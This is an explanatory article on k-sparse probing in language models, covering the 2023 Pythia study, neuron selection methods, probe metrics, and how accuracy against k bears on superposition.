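# How k-sparse probing locates features in individual neurons

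## What a k-sparse probe is and what it is for

A k-sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as its language, from at most k of a language model's neurons. Researchers use it to find out where in a model a property shows up, and whether one neuron is enough to detect it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues set out the method and applied it to seven language models. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations that trained neural networks perform.

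### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words but may be fragments. For example, "Harvard" is a single token after a space, but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. At each position, the stream is a vector (a list of numbers) equal to the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,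 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

Inside an MLP layer, the step that matters for probing is

a = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the residual stream vector after a normalisation step, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each element separately. The models in the 2023 study use GELU as σ, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix then maps the vector a back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream.

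A neuron is one element of the activation vector a. Neuron j has its own weights w_j and bias b_j, so its activation on a given token is a_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j). Some authors use "neuron" for an element of any vector in the network, but Gurnee and colleagues use it only for values just after the nonlinearity σ, for a reason that bears on whether the method can work.

### Why probe after the nonlinearity

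There is no reason in principle for a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. If we rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match, every coordinate would hold a different number but the model would behave exactly as before.

An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Interpretability researchers call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes single neurons more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful, but, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out, it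 does not guarantee that they are.

There is also a reason to prefer the values after σ to those just before it. The model next applies a linear map to a, so the rest of the network can use weighted sums of the elements of a. A linear probe computes the same kind of weighted sum.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the privileged-basis argument on two-word phrases such as "social security". They trained one-neuron probes on the most promising neurons in early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, did the same with random directions, and compared the best 50 of each. The neurons detected the phrases better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported further support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would reproduce its handling of subject–verb agreement. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than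 sets of coordinates from the MLP layers' outputs. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

The contrast with the residual stream is less clean in practice than in theory, because the stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimisation algorithm used in training.

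The definition of a neuron also needs a small adjustment for many newer models, which have "gated" MLP layers. In these layers, each neuron's activation is the product of a nonlinear term and a linear term. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, still call these products neurons, but they count each neuron as two units, one per sign, because the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

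### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as "this text is French" or "this token is a verb". This definition is loose, but the field has not agreed on a replacement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three candidates but did not commit to any.

A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that activates for a feature of Python code and also for a feature of romance novels. Because a passage is rarely both, the rest of the network could use context to distinguish which feature had activated the neuron.

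If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, we should expect it to have polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on synthetic data. When five features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features along directions that were not quite at right angles. These features interfered with each other, so one active feature looked like slight activity in others. Language models plausibly face the same trade-off because their training text contains so many names, phrases and facts.

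Superposition is the main obstacle to interpreting a model one neuron at a time. If features share neurons, a combination of neurons may indicate French, with no single "French neuron". But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because a layer with enough neurons for all its features might still store them along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

### The probe and the choice of k

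Probing in general is older than any of this. One runs a model on labelled examples, records its internal activations, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. In a linear probe the classifier is a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues use logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability:

P(feature present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β · a + β₀)))

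Training fits the weights β and the constant β₀. The probe is k-sparse if at most k entries of β are non-zero, so it uses at most k of the layer's neurons. With k = 1, the probe applies a cut-off to the activation of a single neuron.

Different values of k suit different questions. A dense probe, which may use every neuron, tests whether the layer as a whole carries the information. A probe with k = 1 tests whether any one neuron is enough. The values in between show roughly how many neurons it takes to match the dense probe, which is evidence about how spread out the feature is across neurons.

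A k-sparse probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of probing in general. The probe is trained separately from the model, and a property can be present in the activations without playing any part in the model's predictions. Evidence that the model uses the property has to come from intervening on the neuron.

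### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe, because most features are absent from most text. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 passages in a test set are French, and a probe flags 120 passages as French, 90 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged passages that are French: 90 / 120 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of French passages that the probe flags: 90 / 100 = 0.90.
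- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

This probe classifies 96% of the passages correctly, but a probe that never flagged anything would get 90%. The second probe has an F1 of zero because its recall is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a probe cannot make up for poor precision by flagging everything.

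### Why limit k

Gurnee and colleagues give three reasons for keeping k small, the simplest being that it helps locate a feature. A successful one-neuron probe leaves one candidate neuron, while a successful dense probe on one layer of the largest model they studied leaves 16,384, one for each of its weights.

Small probes also have little capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much probes memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 random tags, the same in every context, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones. Hewitt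 and Liang call the gap between a probe's real-tag and random-tag accuracy selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the model or from the probe.

A one-neuron probe fits only one weight and one constant, so it can memorise almost nothing. The best of 16,384 neurons may still look good partly by luck, which a separate test set helps to detect. Even then, the chosen neuron may not be dedicated to the feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean score of 0.988 from neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Yet the text on which each chosen neuron was most active contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, so outside the probing dataset the neurons were mostly responding to something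 else.

The remaining reason is that, for small k, exact optimisation methods can sometimes prove that no other set of neurons fits the training data better. They are needed because a layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 134 million pairs and over 700 billion triples, so trying every set soon becomes impractical. Earlier work had no such guarantee. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a linear probe on all neurons at once, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and retrained the probe on the highest-ranked ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared several such rankings and found that the usual test did not separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the classifier, since some probes did better with a deliberately bad ranking than others did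 with their own supposedly best one. If a pair of neurons is proved to be the best fit and still classifies badly, a poor ranking cannot be the cause.

### The 2023 study

Gurnee and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. All seven models were trained on the same text, The Pile, in the same order, so differences in training data don't confound comparisons between model sizes.

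| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

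The features came in ten collections: the natural language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, the part of The Pile a document came from, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, morphology (such as verb tense), surface properties such as capital letters, two-word compounds, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people such as occupation. Each category within a collection became a separate yes-or-no feature, so nine languages gave nine features, and there were over 100 features in total. The researchers trained probes for every feature on every layer of every model, using a range of values of k.

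The seven models Gurnee and colleagues studied all come from one family, and the largest is small by present standards. They also looked only at yes-or-no features, and were not confident that their findings would carry over to continuous ones. Later work has applied the method to other models and to units other than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used sparse probes on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to compare neurons with transcoders, which are separately trained sparse approximations of an MLP layer. The neurons did at least as well on every model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses probes with k set to 1, 20 and 100 on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active units.

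### The procedure in order

1. Choose a feature and collect examples with and without it, taking care over what the negative examples contain.
2. Run the model on the examples and record each layer's activations just after the nonlinearity, either at single tokens or averaged over a passage.
3. Select k neurons in each layer, usually after a quick filter has discarded the least promising.
4. Train a logistic probe on those k neurons alone.
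5. Compute precision, recall and F1 on examples that the probe has not seen.
6. Repeat for other values of k and compare the scores across values and layers.
7. Record the chosen neuron's activations on a much wider range of text, then fix its activation at zero and measure what happens to the model's predictions.

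## Preparing the examples and selecting the neurons

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones. The feature it finds therefore depends partly on the negatives, and poorly chosen negatives can lead a researcher to mislabel a neuron.

### Choosing the negative examples

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature they call is_politician. Suppose every example is a person's name, labeled by whether that person is a politician. A neuron that activates for all political content, including phrases such as "The Democratic Party", might separate the two groups as well as a neuron that activates only for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens instead, very few of them will belong to people's names, so a neuron for people in general would also score well. To rule out both mistakes, the negatives need to include people who are not politicians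 and political text that does not name a politician. Even then, the researcher has to guess which related features the model might represent.

To build their occupation dataset, Gurnee and colleagues took names from Wikidata, a public database, and found passages in The Pile that mention them. The dataset covers six occupations, so the negative examples for politicians are actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers. These examples help rule out neurons that respond to people in general, but do little to rule out neurons that respond to political content. Gurnee and colleagues probed only the surname, because first names carry information about properties such as gender. No name appeared more than three times.

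They handled other collections similarly. When they probed for verb tense, all the negatives were verbs. For the numerators of fractions in LaTeX documents, half the negatives came from denominators and half were random tokens.

Random negatives are a particular problem when the feature resembles other, rare features. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of arXiv papers, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the underlying text. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

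### The compound-word dataset

The dataset for two-word compounds is a good model of how to choose negatives, because it targets the two most obvious wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues started from the thousand most common alphabetical word pairs in the test portion of The Pile. They kept pairs in which neither word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, and then picked out by hand 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors". For each pair they collected passages of 24 tokens:

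- 2,000 ending in the full pair, such as "social security"
- 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different second word, such as "social media"
- 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different first word, such as "national security"

The probe reads the activations at the last token. A neuron that only detects "security" would flag all 2,000 positives and 4,000 of the negatives. Its recall would be 1, its precision 0.33 and its F1 0.5. With random negatives, the same neuron would score almost perfectly.

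The design does not test neurons on unrelated phrases, so a neuron that activates for "social security" and for hundreds of other phrases can still get a high score. Gurnee and colleagues found many such neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the design for their 1,500 phrases, with 1,600 positives and 800 negatives of each type, so their scores have the same limitation. This helps to explain why their chosen neurons scored so well even though the text that activated them most almost never contained the phrase.

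### Single tokens and averages

Some features, such as being in French, belong to a whole passage. A neuron that represents such a feature may activate only on certain tokens, and the researcher does not know in advance which ones, so sampling tokens at random could miss them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and trained the probe on the averages. They did this for natural languages, programming languages and the sources of documents. For code, they left out the first 50 tokens of each passage, which often contain licences and other boilerplate.

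Averaging loses information about where in the passage a neuron was active. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every token of a French passage, while another has an activation of 4 on the nouns, which make up a quarter of the tokens, and 0 elsewhere. Both average 1, so the probe cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Only the activations on individual tokens show the difference.

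Averaging also does not remove confounding in the passages. All the natural-language examples come from parliamentary proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes may have detected a style or topic instead of the intended feature.

Another option is to record activations at a single fixed position. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used the last token of each text, which the model processes with all the earlier tokens as context. This avoids the averaging problem but misses any neuron that was active only on earlier tokens.

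### The size of the search

Once the examples are ready, the next step is to choose k neurons. For k = 1 this is easy in principle, because a separate probe can be trained on every neuron. For larger k there are too many sets to try. A layer of Pythia 1B has 33,550,336 pairs of neurons and roughly 5 × 10²⁶ sets of eight. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

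Most researchers avoid searching through sets of k neurons by giving each neuron a score and taking the k highest. This is fast, but the k neurons that score highest individually may not form the best set. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, both may rank near the top even though the second adds little to the first.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest score is the mean difference:

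s_j = (average of a_j on positives) − (average of a_j on negatives)

The main text of the 2023 study describes taking the absolute value of this difference, but the formula in its appendix keeps the sign. A neuron that is usually active but becomes inactive when the feature is present can rank near the top by absolute difference, but it ranks near the bottom if the sign is kept. Antverg and Belinkov had already used absolute differences in a ranking they call Probeless. Kantamneni and colleagues also use them, as do Shabalin and Piotrowski.

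The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. A neuron scores highly if its average activations on positive and negative examples are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Gurnee and colleagues estimate it with a nearest-neighbour method. This score can detect relationships that the other two miss, such as a neuron that is moderately active on positives but either silent or very active on negatives. But a linear probe on that one neuron could make little use of this pattern, because it can only apply a single cut-off.

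The weakness of the raw mean difference is that it depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. Consider two neurons:

| | Average on positives | Average on negatives | Standard deviation in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The mean difference is 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so A ranks first by that measure. But A's means are only half a standard deviation apart, while B's are four standard deviations apart. Real activations are skewed, but if we treat them as normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the means would classify about 60% of examples correctly with A and about 98% with B. The F-statistic correctly ranks B first, at 800 compared with 12.5 for A when each class has 100 examples.

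*Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies sparse probing to the units of learned dictionaries. To adjust for scale, it divides each unit's activations by their average non-zero value before taking mean differences. This corrects for the size of the activations but not directly for their spread. If both neurons above were active on every example and the classes were equal in size, the adjusted differences would be 0.5 for A and 1.6 for B.

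### Scoring neurons together

Another way to rank neurons is by their weights in a dense probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did. Gurnee and colleagues do this with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, λ Σ|β_j|, to the training loss. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with the largest weights rank highest. Because the probe fits all the weights at once, a neuron that only duplicates another's information may get little weight.

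Adaptive thresholding extends this idea by retraining as the set of neurons shrinks:

1. Start with all the neurons in the layer, or with a large number that have passed a quick filter.
2. Train a logistic probe on them with a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties. (An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.)
3. Keep a smaller number of neurons, those with the largest absolute weights.
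4. Retrain the probe on these neurons alone, so that the weights adjust to the loss of the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on a fixed schedule until k reaches its smallest value.

Gurnee and colleagues used this method to go from k = 256 down to k = 1. One pass gives a probe at every value of k on the schedule. A neuron dropped early cannot return, so the method could lose a neuron that belongs in the best small set. This could happen if several similar neurons shared the weight at an early step, making each look unimportant.

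### Optimal sparse probing

Optimal sparse probing treats the choice of neurons and the fitting of weights as one problem. The method comes from Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*. In the notation used so far, the problem is to choose β and β₀ so as to minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, β · aᵢ + β₀) + (1/2γ)‖β‖²  subject to  ‖β‖₀ ≤ k

Here aᵢ is the vector of activations on example i, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The function ℓ measures how badly the probe does on an example. The second term is an L2 penalty, which is stronger when γ is smaller. The constraint limits the number of non-zero weights, written ‖β‖₀, to k.

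Bertsimas and colleagues then separate the choice of neurons from the choice of weights. Let s be a list of zeros and ones, with sⱼ = 1 if the probe may use neuron j. Let c(s) be the lowest cost that any probe can reach with those neurons. The problem becomes

minimise c(s)  subject to  sⱼ ∈ {0, 1} and Σⱼ sⱼ ≤ k

This is useful because c is convex, so a flat plane that touches its graph at one point never rises above it elsewhere. To show this, they rewrite the training problem in its dual form, with one variable αᵢ per training example:

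c(s) = max over α of [ −Σᵢ ℓ̂(yᵢ, αᵢ) − (γ/2) Σⱼ sⱼ (α · Aⱼ)² ]

Here the αᵢ must sum to zero, Aⱼ lists neuron j's activations on all the examples, and ℓ̂ is a function derived from ℓ. For any fixed α, the bracket is linear in s. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so c is convex.

The dual form also gives the slope of c for every neuron. If α* is the best α for the current selection, the slope for neuron j is −(γ/2)(α* · Aⱼ)². Training a probe on one set of neurons therefore also gives the slopes for all the neurons outside the set, with almost no extra computation.

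The algorithm uses these slopes to rule out selections without training a probe on each:

1. Choose a starting selection with a fast heuristic, train a probe on it, and compute the cost and slopes.
2. Use them to construct a plane that touches c at that selection and lies on or below it everywhere else. This is a cutting plane.
3. Find the selection with the lowest possible cost according to all the planes so far. That cost is a lower bound on what any selection can achieve.
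4. Train a probe on this selection to find its real cost. The lowest real cost so far is an upper bound on the optimum.
5. Stop if the two bounds are equal. Otherwise, add a plane at the new selection and return to step 3.

For example, suppose that there are three neurons and k = 1. A probe on neuron 1 has a loss of 60, and the plane's slopes for the three neurons are −30, −50 and −10. Replacing neuron 1 with neuron 2 changes the plane's value to 60 + 30 − 50 = 40, and replacing it with neuron 3 gives 60 + 30 − 10 = 80. A probe on neuron 3 would therefore have a loss of at least 80, so we can rule it out without training it. A probe on neuron 2 could have a loss as low as 40, so we train one and find that its loss is 45. This is lower than the loss for either of the other neurons, so neuron 2 is optimal.

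The loop must end because there are finitely many selections and each plane gives the exact value of c at the selection where the two touch. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (Bertsimas and Van Parys, 2017) first used this approach for regression, where a formula gives c(s) directly. Classification has no such formula, so each evaluation of c(s) requires training a classifier.

In tests on synthetic data, Bertsimas and colleagues found that the algorithm reached the best selection quickly and spent much of its time proving that no other selection was better. More training examples made the proof easier, reducing the number of planes from thousands to fewer than twenty. They also applied the method to 14,858 genes from lung cancer patients, where it classified tumours with 50 genes about as well as an L1-regularised classifier did with 171.

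### What the guarantee covers

In the 2023 study, the guarantee of optimality applied only to neurons that passed an initial filter. Before applying any selection method, Gurnee and colleagues filtered the neurons in each layer by mean difference, keeping 1,024 for most methods but only 50 for optimal sparse probing. In a Pythia 1B layer, the proof therefore covers only 1,225 of the more than 33 million possible pairs of neurons. If the filter discarded a neuron like B in the example above, exact optimisation could not recover it.

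The proof also applies only to the loss and penalty used to select the neurons. The selection step used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(β · a + β₀)), which is zero once an example is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The final probe was a logistic regression on the selected neurons, and the best set for the hinge loss may not be the best for the logistic loss. The L2 penalty was fixed, and the researchers note that it often has to be fairly strong for the algorithm to finish quickly. A strong penalty favours neurons with large activations, because they can have the same effect with smaller weights.

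They stopped each run after 60 seconds. Many runs reached this limit, especially at larger values of k, and so have no proof of optimality. They may still have found the best set, since proving that a set is best usually takes longer than finding it. Even a set proven to fit the training examples best may not score best on new ones.

### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on every combination of model and feature. For each, they took the layer with the highest F1 on held-out examples, then averaged the results. They did not include adaptive thresholding in this comparison.

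| Method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 4 | F1 at k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.24 |
| L1-regularised weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.80 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.03 |

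At k = 1, mean difference does as well as any other method and takes a fraction of the time. As k grows, the methods that consider neurons together score higher than those that rank them individually, as we would expect if the individual rankings select redundant neurons. Optimal sparse probing has the highest score from k = 2 to k = 5, and L1-regularised weights from k = 6 to k = 8. The L1 heuristic can beat the "optimal" method because it had 1,024 candidates and the optimal method had only 50.

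Mean difference and the F-statistic gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the problem of scale mattered little on average. But this is weak evidence, because both methods chose from neurons that had already passed a filter based on mean difference. In a 16,384-neuron layer of the largest model, that filter had removed 15 of every 16 neurons.

The agreement at k = 1 has a parallel in work on sparse autoencoders. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word. Choosing the latent with the largest positive weight in an L1-regularised probe gave nearly the same results as choosing the latent whose direction best matched that of a dense probe. In most cases a single latent stood out, so any reasonable rule would probably have selected it.

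Random neurons did surprisingly well. If a fifth of the examples are positive, a probe that flags everything has an F1 of 0.33, yet probes on one random neuron averaged 0.573. Part of this may come from choosing the best of 6 to 32 layers after seeing the scores. The filter may also have helped, if it applied to the random neurons too. Still, other studies have found that random neurons carry a lot of information. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues trained part-of-speech classifiers on neurons from BERT, an earlier language model. Accuracy was 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 when the neurons were chosen by the best ranking method they tested.

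The benefit of selection also depends on the task. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) used neurons to detect factual errors in models' answers and compared selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On the question set TriviaQA, the selected neurons did better for every model and every number of neurons. On TruthfulQA, they did better for Mistral up to 64 neurons and slightly better for Llama up to 128, but never for Qwen. A high score for a selected set therefore means little without a score for random sets of the same size.

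Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising layers and neurons, then an exact one to improve and check the result. Mean difference seems a sensible default at k = 1, but the F-statistic would be worth adding because it takes almost no extra computation and does not depend on scale.

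### Can a good classifier hide a bad ranking?

All the scores above come from training a classifier on the selected neurons, so Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a good classifier can make up for a bad ranking applies to them. Their tests used multilingual BERT and 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They paired two classifiers with three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random order.

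In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. A classifier that assumes normally distributed activations often performed better, partly because it memorised the labels of individual words. On other attributes that assumption failed, and the classifier did badly with any ranking. For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better with the other classifier's ranking than with its own.

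Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training the same kind of logistic probe after every selection method, so differences in their table cannot come from the type of classifier. But using the same classifier throughout may still favour some rankings. Fan and colleagues found that rankings based on a linear classifier's weights tended to score higher when a linear classifier was also used for evaluation. When they instead scored each ranking by its agreement with the others, Probeless came first, although it had not had the highest classification accuracy. The lead of L1-regularised weights at k = 8 could partly come from a similarity between the ranking method and the probe used to evaluate it.

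When a run finishes, exact selection avoids the problem among the 50 candidates because it does not rank them. The problem remains in the previous step, where those 50 were chosen by ranking neurons by mean difference. A researcher could check how much that step affects the result by repeating the search with more candidates, or with candidates chosen by the F-statistic. Exact selection also does not show whether the model uses the selected neurons. Antverg and Belinkov investigated that question separately by changing neurons' values.

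## Reading how accuracy changes with k

A single score is hard to interpret. An F1 of 0.83 at k = 1 could come from a neuron dedicated to the feature, or from one of many neurons that each carry part of the signal. Probes at other values of k help distinguish these cases.

### Three shapes of curve

Gurnee and colleagues varied k from 256 down to 1, took the best layer's F1 at each k, and averaged over the features in a collection. These averages are useful for comparing models, but they can hide what happens to a single feature. If one feature needs two neurons and another needs six, their F1 scores drop sharply at different values of k, but the average appears to decline gradually. A plot of one feature in one layer is better for interpreting particular neurons.

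The curve of F1 against k can take three broad shapes. If F1 is still high at k = 1, the remaining neuron may be dedicated to the feature, but the score alone can't confirm this because it depends on the negative examples. If F1 stays high down to some small k and then drops suddenly, the probe needs several neurons. If F1 keeps rising slowly up to large k, the signal is spread across many neurons.

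The 2023 study's clearest example of a signal spread across many neurons came from CounterFact, a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. The researchers had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron, but sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about k = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect the probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself. The stopping point may be an artefact of their usual filter, which kept 1,024 neurons per layer. If they applied it here, the probe had no more neurons to add.

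Similarly, a dense probe detected prefixes and suffixes fairly well, but sparse probes did not. The researchers think this is because the token embedding already contains such single-token properties, so a neuron that detects them would be mostly redundant.

Accuracy should improve somewhat with k whatever the neurons represent. Even randomly chosen neurons scored steadily higher as k increased. A rising curve is therefore informative only when compared with the curve for randomly chosen neurons.

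### Why a sudden drop does not prove superposition

A sudden drop in accuracy may indicate superposition, with the feature stored across several polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the feature may instead be a union or an intersection of simpler features, each with its own neuron. Three toy cases show how similar the results can look. In each, half the examples are positive and a neuron is either on or off.

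- Union: the feature is "athlete", and the layer has one neuron for each of five equally common sports. Each neuron is on for athletes in its own sport and never on for non-athletes. The probe flags an example if any of its neurons is on.
- Superposition: three polysemantic neurons are always on when the feature is present. Each is also on for 30% of negatives, independently of the others, because of unrelated features. The probe flags an example if all its neurons are on.
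- Intersection: the feature is "living female soccer player", and the layer has separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player". Each of these simpler features is present in 30% of negatives, again independently. The probe again requires all its neurons to be on.

With k neurons, the union probe has a precision of 1 and a recall of k/5, so its F1 is 2k/(5 + k). In the other two cases, recall is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.3ᵏ, so F1 is 2/(2 + 0.3ᵏ).

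| k | Union: precision | Union: recall | Union: F1 | Other two cases: precision | Other two cases: recall | Other two cases: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.769 | 1.00 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.917 | 1.00 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.974 | 1.00 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

In all three cases F1 falls as k shrinks, but precision and recall distinguish the union from the other two. With too few neurons, a union probe misses positives, which lowers recall, while a superposition or intersection probe raises false alarms, which lowers precision. F1 alone would be misleading, because a probe that flagged every example would have an F1 of 0.67, twice that of the one-neuron union probe, which never raises a false alarm.

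Co-activation separates the cases in the same way. In the union, exactly one of the five neurons is on for each athlete, whereas in the other two cases all three neurons are on for every positive example.

Neither check can separate superposition from intersection, because the toy versions produce identical data. The two differ in what else activates the neurons, since each neuron has one coherent meaning in the intersection, such as "female", but several unrelated ones in superposition. The intersection is realistic because the researchers found individual neurons in Pythia 6.9B that track a person's gender and whether the person is alive.

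Even finding a set of polysemantic neurons that jointly detect a feature does not prove superposition. Superposition is a claim about all the features in a layer, so evidence about one feature cannot establish it.

### Compound words in early layers

The best evidence for superposition in the 2023 study comes from compound words. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that activate for "social security" but mostly not for phrases that contain only one of the two words. Each neuron also activates for many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They give similar examples for all 21 compounds, from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

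This works because the neurons all respond to "social security" but share few of their other triggers. An unrelated phrase may activate one of them strongly, but it rarely activates all three. Two-word phrases also suit this scheme unusually well because only one can end at any given token. The model never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so it only needs to distinguish one phrase from another. Every compound-word neuron the researchers found had higher recall than precision, as expected in the superposition case above.

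The paper's argument that features outnumber neurons rests on the number of phrases, names and facts that a model handles. Its example is that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). This is plausible, but it is an inference about what models must be doing, because the paper does not count the features in a layer.

The weights provide some indirect support. Suppose a network stores n mutually exclusive features in only two dimensions, as n equally spaced points on a circle of radius α. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the active point with that feature's own point, adds a bias b and applies ReLU. The active feature's dot product with itself is α², and with its nearest neighbour it is α² cos(2π/n). To output 1 for the active feature and 0 for all others, the network needs

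α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

Going from 5 features to 100 raises α from 1.2 to 22.5 and lowers b from −0.45 to −506, so packing in more features requires larger weights and more negative biases. When the researchers multiplied each neuron's input weight norm by its bias, the early layers of every model showed this pattern. They infer that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. They also note that the construction describes storage in a few dimensions, with one neuron per feature, and that something else could explain the weights.

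In the test of the privileged basis, neurons detected compounds better than random directions did, even though the researchers had equal numbers of each to choose from. Usually one to five neurons stood out for each compound, but the rest of the best 50 still had high F1 scores.

A related experiment used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. F1 treats a positive example with a probability of 0.6 the same as one with 0.99, but their log losses are 0.51 and 0.01. Log loss can therefore keep improving after F1 has levelled off. This further improvement matters because a model may need a wide margin between a feature and its competitors, not just a correct classification.

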